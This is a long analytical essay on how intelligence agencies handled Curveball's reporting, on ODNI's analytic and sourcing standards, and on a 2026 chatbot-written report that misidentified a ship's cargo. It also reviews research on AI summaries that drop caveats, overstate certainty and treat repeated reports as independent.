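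Curlee's article also presents the Iraq episode as a textbook case of "cherry-picking", in which leaders bypass the normal process and promote whatever intelligence suits them. That description fits the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, where specialists' dissents stayed classified, better than it fits Curveball. The agencies had jointly endorsed his story, so Bush and Powell did not need to bypass them to find it.

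### Whether better methods would have changed the answer

The political scientist Robert Jervis accepted that the agencies had made serious errors, but argued that better methods would have lowered the analysts' confidence without reversing their conclusion. Iraq had made biological weapons, lied about them and failed to account for them, so a careful analyst in 2002 would probably still have thought it had some.

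The Commission partly agreed. It criticised analysts for never asking whether Saddam might have given up his weapons to escape sanctions but stayed vague about it to look strong. However, it doubted that asking would have changed their judgment, because the specialists on Iraqi politics shared their assumptions.

Jervis takes the available evidence as given, but analysts saw little contrary evidence partly because of how the agencies had collected intelligence. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons left. One said Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Collectors tended to treat such claims as disinformation, and they disparaged or did not pursue people who might have offered another view.

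How far Jervis is right about Curveball depends on the judgment. The agencies suspected that Iraq was reviving its biological programme before they heard of Curveball, and they would probably have kept suspecting it without him. The claim about trucks would have collapsed, because the other three sources were too weak to support it. The chemical weapons analysts had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little left, and they might have continued to do so.

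Expressing less confidence could have mattered even where the conclusion stayed the same. A member of Congress might well vote for war if told that Baghdad had biological weapons, but hesitate if told that it probably had some and that the best source was a man US intelligence had never questioned.

### The new rules

In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. The Lawfare article *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) says Congress acted mainly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that the errors over Iraq also influenced the law. Congress required the director's office, ODNI, to make someone responsible for the quality and political independence of analysis.

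The agencies had already started to make changes. In September 2004 the CIA began describing its sources more fully in raw reports. The National Intelligence Council required each agency to verify the reliability of its own sources before an estimate used them. It also brought the Directorate of Operations and Defense HUMINT into the drafting from the start, so that officers who doubted a source could learn how heavily an estimate relied on him.

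ODNI issued its general rules in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It revised them in 2015 and reapproved them in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), separates two things that the October 2002 estimate ran together:

- **Likelihood** is the chance that something is true or will happen. Analysts who express it must use a fixed set of terms, each with a range. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%.
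- **Confidence** describes how good the basis for the judgment is. Something can be likely on poor evidence, so analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

Analysts should separate what the intelligence contains from what they assume. They should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. They should consider plausible alternatives, acknowledge significant contrary information, and explain how a major judgment differs from earlier ones.

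ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. They should cite the most original report they can use, and must describe anything about the source that bears on the judgment, such as his access, his motives and whether anyone has validated him.

A source summary statement then assesses the evidence as a whole, explaining the strengths and weaknesses of the sources, which of them matter most, and which really corroborate or contradict each other. Readers of the October 2002 estimate needed this more than anything else, but ODNI only "strongly encouraged" analysts to provide it.

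The Commission also wanted warnings to reach everyone who had received a bad report. Mohammad Harith's claims had stayed in use because the fabrication notice was not attached to them. In early 2005 the CIA's director was working on standards for electronically linking original reports to later notices and recalls, but the Commission was unsure whether the agencies could overcome the technical obstacles. Neither directive requires such links, but Directive 206 requires an identifier for each cited report, which should make it easier to find papers that relied on a report that was later withdrawn.

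### The sentence on mobile plants, rewritten

In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies wrote that Baghdad "has transportable facilities for producing bacterial and toxin BW agents", and attributed this to "multiple sensitive sources". The version below follows both directives. It uses only facts that at least one US agency knew when the estimate went to press:

> Iraq has likely built transportable facilities for producing bacterial and toxin agents for biological warfare. We have low confidence in this judgment because one Iraqi émigré supplied nearly all the information, in about 100 reports. A foreign service controls access to him and has found him difficult to handle. No US officer has questioned him, no US agency has confirmed his job or his access to the programme, and he supplied much of his information while seeking asylum. A second foreign service is inclined to believe much of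 it but doubts his reliability. Two other sources have each provided one report of mobile production, but we do not know whether their information is independent of his. We have disregarded another source, whom the DIA judged a fabricator in May 2002. Satellite images show a wall across the path that the émigré says the trucks used, and we have not found any of the facilities. We assume that Iraq has moved or hidden them. If that assumption is wrong, he may have invented his account or described a plan that Iraq never carried out. In December 2000 we could not confirm that Iraq had produced agents, and most of the reporting since then comes from the émigré.

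"Likely" is a generous choice, but the analysts believed the story and probably would not have chosen a weaker word. The directives do not specify which word to use, so an analyst could still have written "very likely" and claimed high confidence in the next sentence. But readers would also have seen the evidence and could have judged that confidence for themselves.

Lack of space does not justify leaving all this out of a summary, because two sentences would have covered it: "Iraq likely has mobile plants for making biological agents. We have low confidence in this, because nearly all the information comes from one émigré whom no American has questioned."

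Assembling the facts would have been harder, because analysts outside the CIA did not know about the BND's difficulties with Curveball. But the author would have had to ask whether anyone had validated him, and might have learned that nobody had.

Directive 206 might also have given false reassurance, because under it analysts take their descriptions of intelligence sources from the original reports. Harith's report described him as "considered reliable", and an analyst who copied those words would have passed on the mistake. The council's separate check by the collecting agency matters because the quality of a description depends on the work of the officers who wrote it.

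The rules would have done less for the public. Under ODNI's directive, agencies remove sourcing information from analytic papers intended for publication. By today's standards, the CIA's October 2002 white paper should have kept the phrase "we judge", but its readers still would not have learned about the lone émigré. Powell's speech was not an analytic product, so even if analysts had given him a properly qualified paper, neither directive would have required him to repeat the qualifications.

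### Whether the agencies follow the rules

Each agency must evaluate its own papers against the standards. ODNI also reviews a selection every year and reports its findings to Congress and the agencies, so the public has little basis for judging how often analysts comply. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questioned whether different reviewers using ODNI's scale would give the same paper the same score and whether the score measured quality. He noted that the document describing the scale did not seem to be publicly available.

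In 2005 the Commission thought that the council's newer estimates were more candid about weak sources and disagreements. Curlee and Feinberg, who are former insiders, write that Directive 203 "did modestly improve matters", mainly because a shared vocabulary made it easier to compare the agencies' papers. They also point out that its main ideas were similar to those that Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, published in 1949.

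The joint assessment of Russia's interference in the 2016 election shows that old problems could return under the new rules. A 2025 CIA review found that the assessment had a compressed timetable, that officials had restricted information too tightly, and that a dossier of unverified allegations about Donald Trump had been included over senior analysts' objections. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, went further, accusing the agency heads of the time of having "created a politically charged environment" (Wiggins, 2025). But a bipartisan Senate investigation had earlier endorsed the assessment, according to Curlee, so the flawed process had not necessarily led to a wrong conclusion.

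In July 2026 the White House released a three-page CIA note to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The agencies had jointly concluded that China had not intended to try. Curlee found that the note had no date, no named office, no description of its sources and none of the required language about likelihood. A note on Venezuela from the CIA's analytical directorate, in the same release, had all of these. Directive 206 could excuse a public document for omitting source descriptions, but not for omitting the date or the language about likelihood.

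### The safeguards in 2026

Directive 203 sets rules for what analysts write but gives them little protection from superiors who dislike it. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government had not directed the criminal gang Tren de Aragua to enter the United States. This conclusion undercut the Trump administration's case in court. Curlee, who had commissioned the assessment as a White House official, writes that an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" it. He refused, and Gabbard had him escorted out of the building.

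The CIA later retracted 19 finished papers, saying they had failed to meet standards of objectivity. Stabile (2026) argued in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* that the analysis in one of them, on women in white supremacist violence, was strong. The administration says it is restoring objectivity and ending the political misuse of intelligence. The Curveball case showed that any director needs the power to withdraw bad work, so Curlee does not propose abolishing it. She wants Congress to require a written explanation for every recall, sent to the intelligence committees with any dissents preserved.

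Curlee has a personal grievance, since she says the Trump administration fired her from the National Security Council for being transgender. But other officials raised similar concerns with Reuters. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, quote two former officials and a serving one who said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. The officials did not say which subjects the analysts were avoiding. In 2004 the inquiries looked for analysts who would say they had changed their judgments under pressure, and found none. A review of finished papers cannot detect this kind of self-censorship, because the analysts never write the assessments they expect to be unwelcome.

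An analyst can complain to ODNI's ombudsman, who is supposed to work independently but reports to ODNI's deputy director for mission integration. In mid-2026, Bill Pulte, then acting Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the head of the mission integration office as one of his first acts, according to Curlee and Feinberg. He also dismissed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council.

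Banco and Landay reported in November 2026 that the CIA, the council's main author, had already stopped co-writing its assessments the year before, during a dispute with Gabbard's office. The council then produced fewer assessments, and five current and former officials said that none had focused on the war with Iran. The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in providing assessments through the council and the President's Daily Brief. An ODNI official said that the number of assessments remained close to "historic trendlines".

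Joint assessments can be wrong, as the October 2002 estimate was, but that estimate did record the State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme and the Air Force's dissent on Iraq's unmanned aircraft. When the CIA writes alone, its analysts must still follow Directive 203, but other agencies cannot add dissenting footnotes. Its assessments also do not go through the National Intelligence Council's check on sources, which officials introduced because of Curveball.

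Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August 2026, has resumed briefings to Congress on election threats that Gabbard's office had stopped. One official told Reuters that Clayton "recognizes the value" of the council. Tensions between ODNI and the CIA had eased since Gabbard resigned in June, but two officials said in November that problems from the dispute remained.

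## The AI-written report about a Chinese ship in 2026

ODNI last revised its standards for analysts in 2015, years before chatbots could draft intelligence reports. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an analyst in a US special operations command used an AI chatbot to write a report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship, but called off the operation when officials discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

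### What CNN reported

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarised CNN's account for the shipping news site gCaptain. With a few details from other outlets' summaries, the sequence was as follows:

1. The analyst had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. This information came from Special Operations Command Pacific, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*.
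2. The analyst asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
4. US forces planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and military aircraft took off.
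5. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found the mistake and stopped.

All of CNN's sources were anonymous, and some parts of the story had more support than others. The table is based on the passage of CNN's article that appears in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

| What CNN reported | Who told CNN |
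|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| A chatbot had misidentified the cargo | No separate count in this passage |

CNN described its four sources as "familiar with the episode", which could describe an officer who helped plan the boarding or someone who read about it afterwards. If all four had read the same internal review, their agreement would add little to the evidence in that review. Readers can't tell how the four learned of the episode, though CNN's reporters presumably know.

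Many other outlets carried the story, but the summaries from gCaptain, TechSpot and the news agency AFP all cite CNN, so they do not confirm it. Some retellings changed the details. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributed the detail about aircraft to "the two other sources", although one of CNN's sources for it had also described the boarding party. It also said that the analyst had discovered the use of AI, while CNN had credited officials who examined the analyst's report. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, attributed "entirely false" to CNN's "sources", though only one had said it. These errors are small, but within two days of the story's publication, two of the three had made it look better supported than it was.

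CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. According to TechSpot, an official who knew about the military's use of AI told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial one with government intelligence added.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. AFP also asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, but had no answer when it published its account, which appeared in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). No official confirmation or denial seems to have followed. Feng quoted two Chinese analysts but no statement from the Chinese government.

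The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. If the United States had boarded the ship and found harmless cargo, the result might have been only a diplomatic protest. But the crew could have resisted, and the United States was already fighting a war in the region, so the source had reason to be alarmed.

### A false answer in a familiar format

The chatbot gave a false answer, and the analyst then put it in a format that made it look as if it had been checked.

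It is unclear how the chatbot arrived at its answer. TechSpot calls the mistake a hallucination, the usual term for content that an AI system makes up. The chatbot may have invented an item that was not on the manifest, or it may have read the manifest correctly and drawn a bad conclusion from it. Many industrial goods have both civilian and military uses, as Iraq's fermenters did, and someone who asks what a part could be for may get an answer that is possible but very unlikely. A bad conclusion would be harder to catch than an invented item, because it might take a nuclear engineer to spot, while a reader could find an invented item by comparing the report with the manifest.

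The mix of sources could have made the answer harder to check. Claims from an intercepted message and a public website deserve different amounts of trust. If a chatbot merges them into one paragraph without labeling their sources, the analyst has to work out where each claim came from before judging the answer.

The standard format then hid how little work might have gone into the conclusion. Schuler writes that it apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Before chatbots, the format was some sign of effort, because a trained person had to spend time writing the report and would usually think about the evidence while writing. An AI system can produce the same layout and tone in seconds, whether the statement it starts from is true or false. The CIA's artists had a similar effect on Curveball's story when they turned his crude sketches into careful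 drawings.

A more accurate chatbot would give fewer false answers, but it would not solve the problem with the format and might make it worse, because readers who have seen a hundred sound reports in the same style will probably look less closely at the next one. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer and labeled it as such, someone would very likely have asked to see the manifest before sending aircraft.

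According to CNN, officials did not find out that AI had helped to generate the report until they examined it. This suggests that the report did not say so, at least not prominently. It is unclear whether a supervisor reviewed it before it circulated.

The officials who took a closer look prevented the boarding, but it is not clear from these accounts who they were or why they looked. They may have been carrying out a routine check that the military makes before any boarding, which would mean that a safeguard worked, though later than it should have. It is also possible that one officer happened to be suspicious and the military was lucky.

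The officials in 2026 also had a much easier job than Colin Powell did in 2003. They needed to determine what a list of goods contained, and the intelligence about the ship was already in American hands. Powell could not check Curveball's reports against the transcripts, because the BND held them. When the officials in 2026 checked the original evidence, they found that it did not support the claim.

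### The note about the school in Minab

Checking the original evidence helps only if that evidence is right. In late February 2026, a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. The Los Angeles Times published the main account of what went wrong, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises.

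The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. Officials reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Mohammad Harith's report had similarly stayed in analysts' files without the notice that he was a fabricator.

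The Decoder's headline describes the note as "saying one was a school", but its article mentions only that the analyst flagged changes. If the analyst had written that the building was a school, anyone who read the note should have removed the building from the target list. A vaguer note about changes would only have been a reason to look again.

The DIA is responsible for the database, known as MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. When Bloomberg asked about these problems, a DIA spokesperson referred to the thorough work of its analysts and did not directly address the flaws or the delay.

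Published figures for the number of people killed vary:

- The Decoder gives an estimated 120 children.
- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, gives more than 150 deaths.
- TechSpot gives 168 people, mostly children.
- Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a news aggregator's summary, gives about 175 to 180, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

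The Decoder's figure counts only children, so it does not necessarily conflict with the higher ones, which include adults.

### What AI did and did not do there

Many people suspected AI at first, because the US military was using it heavily to choose targets in Iran. Anthropic's model Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the contractor Palantir. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Lyngaas reported in CNN's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that such tools sifted data from satellites, intercepted signals and other sources to flag possible targets for commanders. The Pentagon has not explained exactly how it used Claude, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

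None of these accounts shows that Claude picked the school. Even if Claude did, the wrong classification was years old and people had failed to correct it. Air Force Times reported that sources briefed on preliminary findings had told CNN that Central Command created targeting coordinates from outdated DIA intelligence. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed humans, not AI. Planners using the same database without AI could have made the same mistake.

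AI may still have contributed by speeding everything up. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reported that the software had helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers had more time per target than that average suggests, because many people can review targets at the same time and some of the targets had been on file for years. But a commander who has to approve so many targets has less time to ask when anyone last checked a particular building.

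Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans had approved the strike, according to Particle.news. Their approval would have been a weak safeguard if they only confirmed what the database contained. Target vetting, an optional military procedure, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

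Vetting would have worked only with newer information. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. It would therefore date from about 2019, the year the analyst noticed the changes, and might not have shown them clearly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career field and that he could barely find staff for it as early as 2017.

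In the ship incident, a chatbot added a false claim to what the military thought it knew, whereas at Minab the military failed to connect a target with useful information that a person had recorded. AI might have helped at Minab. Some targeting experts suggested automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. The system would not need to be very sophisticated, but it would need access to the databases that the military had left unconnected.

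### How officials use AI to draft reports

There is no public count of how many US defence and intelligence staff write reports with AI, but the Pentagon wants the number to grow. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to give all three million of the department's military and civilian staff access to leading AI models, at every level of classification, according to The Jerusalem Post. CNN reported that officials were trying to bring AI into nearly every part of their work, and that analysts faced growing pressure to use it to send out reports faster.

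The Pentagon also uses AI to write reports that Congress requires, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Congress relies on these reports to hold the military accountable for its spending, and it is unclear how the Pentagon checks their accuracy. In the private sector, the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on businesses' use of AI after the research group GPTZero found AI-generated errors and false claims in the report's case studies.

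The official rules in these accounts are general. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and require staff to use appropriate judgment. But Schuler cites CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Neither Schuler nor The Jerusalem Post mentions any rule requiring the analyst to label AI-written text.

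It is unclear whether ODNI's existing directives covered the analyst's report. If they did, they would have helped somewhat, because Directive 206 requires source references, which would have let any reader with access look up the manifest. But an analyst could cite the manifest correctly and still repeat a chatbot's mistaken conclusion about what the goods were for.

Telling analysts to check a chatbot's output may not be enough either. Defense One (2026) cites researchers at the Wharton business school, who found that people using chatbots spend less and less time checking the results. They sometimes relied on an answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". If intelligence analysts behave the same way, they will check less carefully as they get used to the tool, and pressure to publish quickly will make this worse.

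US officials told CNN that the military had also run into AI hallucinations in other cases, according to TechSpot. Marking which statements came from a chatbot, and whether anyone had compared them with the original evidence, would be more useful than a label such as "AI-assisted". The label would be easy to require, but readers would soon ignore it if most reports carried it. The report on the Chinese ship would have needed one extra sentence: "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest, and no specialist has confirmed this."

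## What experiments show about caveats in AI summaries

The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo made a false claim. A summary can also mislead without saying anything false, by repeating a claim without the doubts attached to it, as US agencies did with Curveball's reports. Researchers have measured how often AI models omit such doubts and, in one study, whether the omission changes readers' decisions.

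### When a shorter text leads to a different decision

The most direct test, *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used 597 documents from large US companies: 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss their results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini summarized each document in 20 bullet points, less than 5% of its length. Two other models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the full document or the summary and judged whether the text pointed to the company's shares gaining more than 5% in the next quarter, losing more than 5%, or neither. The researchers counted a "flip" whenever a model gave different answers for the summary and the full document.

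The summaries flipped the models' answers for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls. Chance explains a small part of this, since the models also changed their answers on 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls when they read the full document again.

The researchers used a model to break the documents into single facts and sort them into headlines, context and boilerplate, to see what the summaries had lost. Context meant caveats, comparisons, offsetting facts and anything else that changed how a reader should take a headline. It made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in their summaries. The calls were shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

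The researchers then took the summaries that had changed an answer and put back some of the missing contextual facts. This restored the original answer for 37% of these filings, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. For calls, the figures were 33% and 19–27%. Lost context therefore explains some of the changed answers, but most did not change back when these facts were restored.

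One of the calls came from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Its managers said Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defence system, was an opportunity but still fluid, and they could not yet put a figure on it. They also warned that they had taken losses on older helicopter and missile programmes and could not rule out more. GPT-5.4-mini wrote that munitions and Golden Dome were "the main new upside" and left out the warning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, kept both qualifications. Gemini rated the full call and DeepSeek's summary neutral, but GPT's summary positive.

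The basic prompt in this experiment made caveats unusually hard to keep. It told the model to put exactly one fact in each bullet and not to combine facts, so the model had to select a claim and its qualification separately. The readers were also models, not investors. A flip shows only that the summary led to a different answer from the full document, not that the answer was worse.

### AI summaries against human ones

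Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5, with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that stated a result more broadly than the original, for example by turning a finding about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this in 26–73% of cases. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and the researchers noted in the preprint that newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

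They also compared AI summaries with human ones and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 10% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, this ratio would imply that about 35% of the AI ones had, rather than nearly 50%, because odds are not the same as probabilities.

Other researchers had reached much more favourable conclusions. Pu and colleagues found in 2023 that people preferred AI summaries to human ones, and they declared conventional research on summarising no longer necessary. Tam and colleagues reported the same year that AI summaries were more factually consistent with their sources.

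Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, repeated the comparison with five much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers who did not know who wrote each summary preferred the human one in 66–90% of pairings. On five-point scales, they rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. But they rated the GPT-5.4 and Claude summaries 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence, so a reader who gives one overall verdict may be rewarding fluency.

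Liu and colleagues think the earlier findings on factual errors came partly from how researchers counted errors. Many tests treat anything that is not in the source as an error, and human writers add more true background than models do. When the researchers checked claims against outside knowledge instead, the human summaries scored higher on average.

That correction is fair for most readers, but less so for someone reading intelligence, who needs to know what the source himself said. If the summariser adds a true detail, an ignorant source can look well informed. Even on the stricter test, though, the human summaries fell below the models' average on only one of the five collections of texts.

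*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 69 people with expertise in machine learning could distinguish three kinds of scientific abstract: those written by humans, those written by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and those written by humans and edited by that model. The participants could not reliably tell them apart. They rated the edited abstracts highest and the model-written ones lowest. These ratings cannot show whether the editing removed any caveats, because readers who see only the edited text do not know what the original said.

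### How models reword doubt

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models preserve an author's degree of certainty when they only have to reword a sentence. Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the paraphrase expressed more certainty, without knowing which was which. In one case, a radiologist wrote that lung disease was one possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and a model's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease.

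Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the new versions expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most models raised it one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. The results were worst when the researchers asked for a scientific finding in the style of The New York Times, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changing the certainty of about three-quarters of the sentences. Journalists' own versions of the same findings changed it in 24% of cases, though the journalists had not been given the same task.

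Some of these judgments are debatable. When 129 people made the same comparisons, they agreed with each other only weakly, although the model matched their average view better than a typical participant did. The results were similar for longer texts. When models paraphrased, simplified or summarised whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims, and they increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. The researchers had validated that part of the method less thoroughly.

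Larger models still made errors of certainty, though not all in the same direction. In the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of sentences and raised it in 32%. GPT-5.4 changed 46% but raised certainty in only 15%, so it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. Weakening claims is also a problem in intelligence work, because readers can miss a well-supported warning when a summary adds doubts that its author never expressed.

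Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, also found wording that was too hesitant. They gave nine models lists of 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a severe allergic reaction. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, and another for how certain the prediction was. ODNI's Directive 203 tells analysts to keep roughly these two judgments separate.

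GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, so it reliably used stronger words for higher probabilities. For certainty it scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", no matter how closely the 100 estimates agreed. Giving them the relevant statistics did not help, so the problem seems to be word choice rather than arithmetic.

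The test probably exaggerates this weakness. The standard deviation of the estimates, by the researchers' formula, was never more than about seven percentage points, so none of the predictions should have been called "completely uncertain", yet models lost points for leaving phrases unused. When the researchers measured certainty by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

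### Rewriting what a model has already rewritten

Several people translated or summarised Curveball's words before an analyst read them. Belem and colleagues imitated such a chain by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. With the scientific findings, nearly all the change in certainty came in the first round. With the X-ray reports, it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. For most of the models, the share of sentences that became less certain hardly changed, whereas random errors would have shifted the wording in both directions.

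The X-ray reports contained about three times as many expressions of doubt per hundred words as the scientific findings, so they may have had more of these to lose in later rounds. Intelligence reports also contain many such expressions.

A paraphrase has room for everything in the original. A summary does not, so repeated summarising will probably lose more. *ConCise* (2026), a paper on systems that search for evidence in several steps, sets out the theory. Let Z be the facts found in the first step and S₁, S₂, …, Sₜ the successive summaries, each written from the one before plus new material. If I(Z; S) is the amount of information that a summary carries about those facts, then

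I(Z; S₁) ≥ I(Z; S₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Z; Sₜ)

unless the system goes back and finds the same facts again. A caveat that is missing from the first summary cannot return in the fifth. The inequality does not say how much disappears at each step, and a careful summariser might lose very little.

### Several reports from one source

Treating Curveball's reports as coming from several people would have made the mobile plants seem far more likely to exist. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether AI models make this mistake. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could judge the claims only from the news reports they were given. The table shows how many claims each model accepted as true.

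| Model | One report | Three identical reprints from different outlets | The same reprints, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Reprints had a very large effect on the two small models, and telling them about the common source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled exact copies much better, but when three outlets each reported a claim in their own words, it accepted all 80 claims. It still accepted 36% when a note identified the three reports as rewrites of one story. Defense HUMINT's reports on Curveball were likewise many different texts from one source.

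*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models heavily discount exact repetition. But *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrased repetition could still sway answers, although larger models tended to be less affected. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for a more credible source.

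A model can also recognise that two reports share an origin and still count them as separate evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical papers on three treatments, including the migraine drug erenumab. For erenumab, the model started with the main paper from a trial called STRIVE. When the researchers asked which of two further papers came from an independent study, it correctly chose the one from another trial, ARISE, in all ten attempts. But when they asked it in a separate conversation to weigh the evidence, it counted a later STRIVE paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts.

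The same thing happened with the other two treatments. The repeated attempts used identical inputs, so this is evidence from three cases, not fifteen. A Defense HUMINT division chief made much the same mistake with Mohammad Harith's report.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap in a much larger test of 13 models on 500 invented disputes between sources. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records did not change which one it sided with. GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice every time the records were swapped.

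Whether the reports had independent origins also affected some models' choices far more than others'. It shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55 and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. These disputes had no correct answer, so a small shift is not necessarily an error. But someone who asks a model to weigh conflicting reports cannot assume that their independence will affect its answer.

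### Why the caveats disappear

Lee and colleagues tested whether the length limit explained the flips by allowing between 5 and 40 bullets for 150 of their documents. With more bullets, the models' estimates moved closer to those they had made from the full text, but flips remained well above the level expected by chance. Belem and colleagues also found changes when models only paraphrased a sentence. A length limit cannot account for those changes, and differences in length did not fully explain them.

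Training may be a deeper cause. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly, and people may prefer decisive ones. In a 2024 study cited by Belem and colleagues, Zhou and others found that a preference for confident wording appeared after this kind of training, and that people gave lower ratings to answers that expressed uncertainty. But that study was about answering questions, and nobody has shown that the same training causes the changes in rewritten text.

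It also does not fit every result, since GPT-5.4 weakened more claims than it strengthened. Models may instead be copying the conventions of whatever they are asked to write. This would explain why newspaper style did so much damage, because journalists often leave out scientists' hedges.

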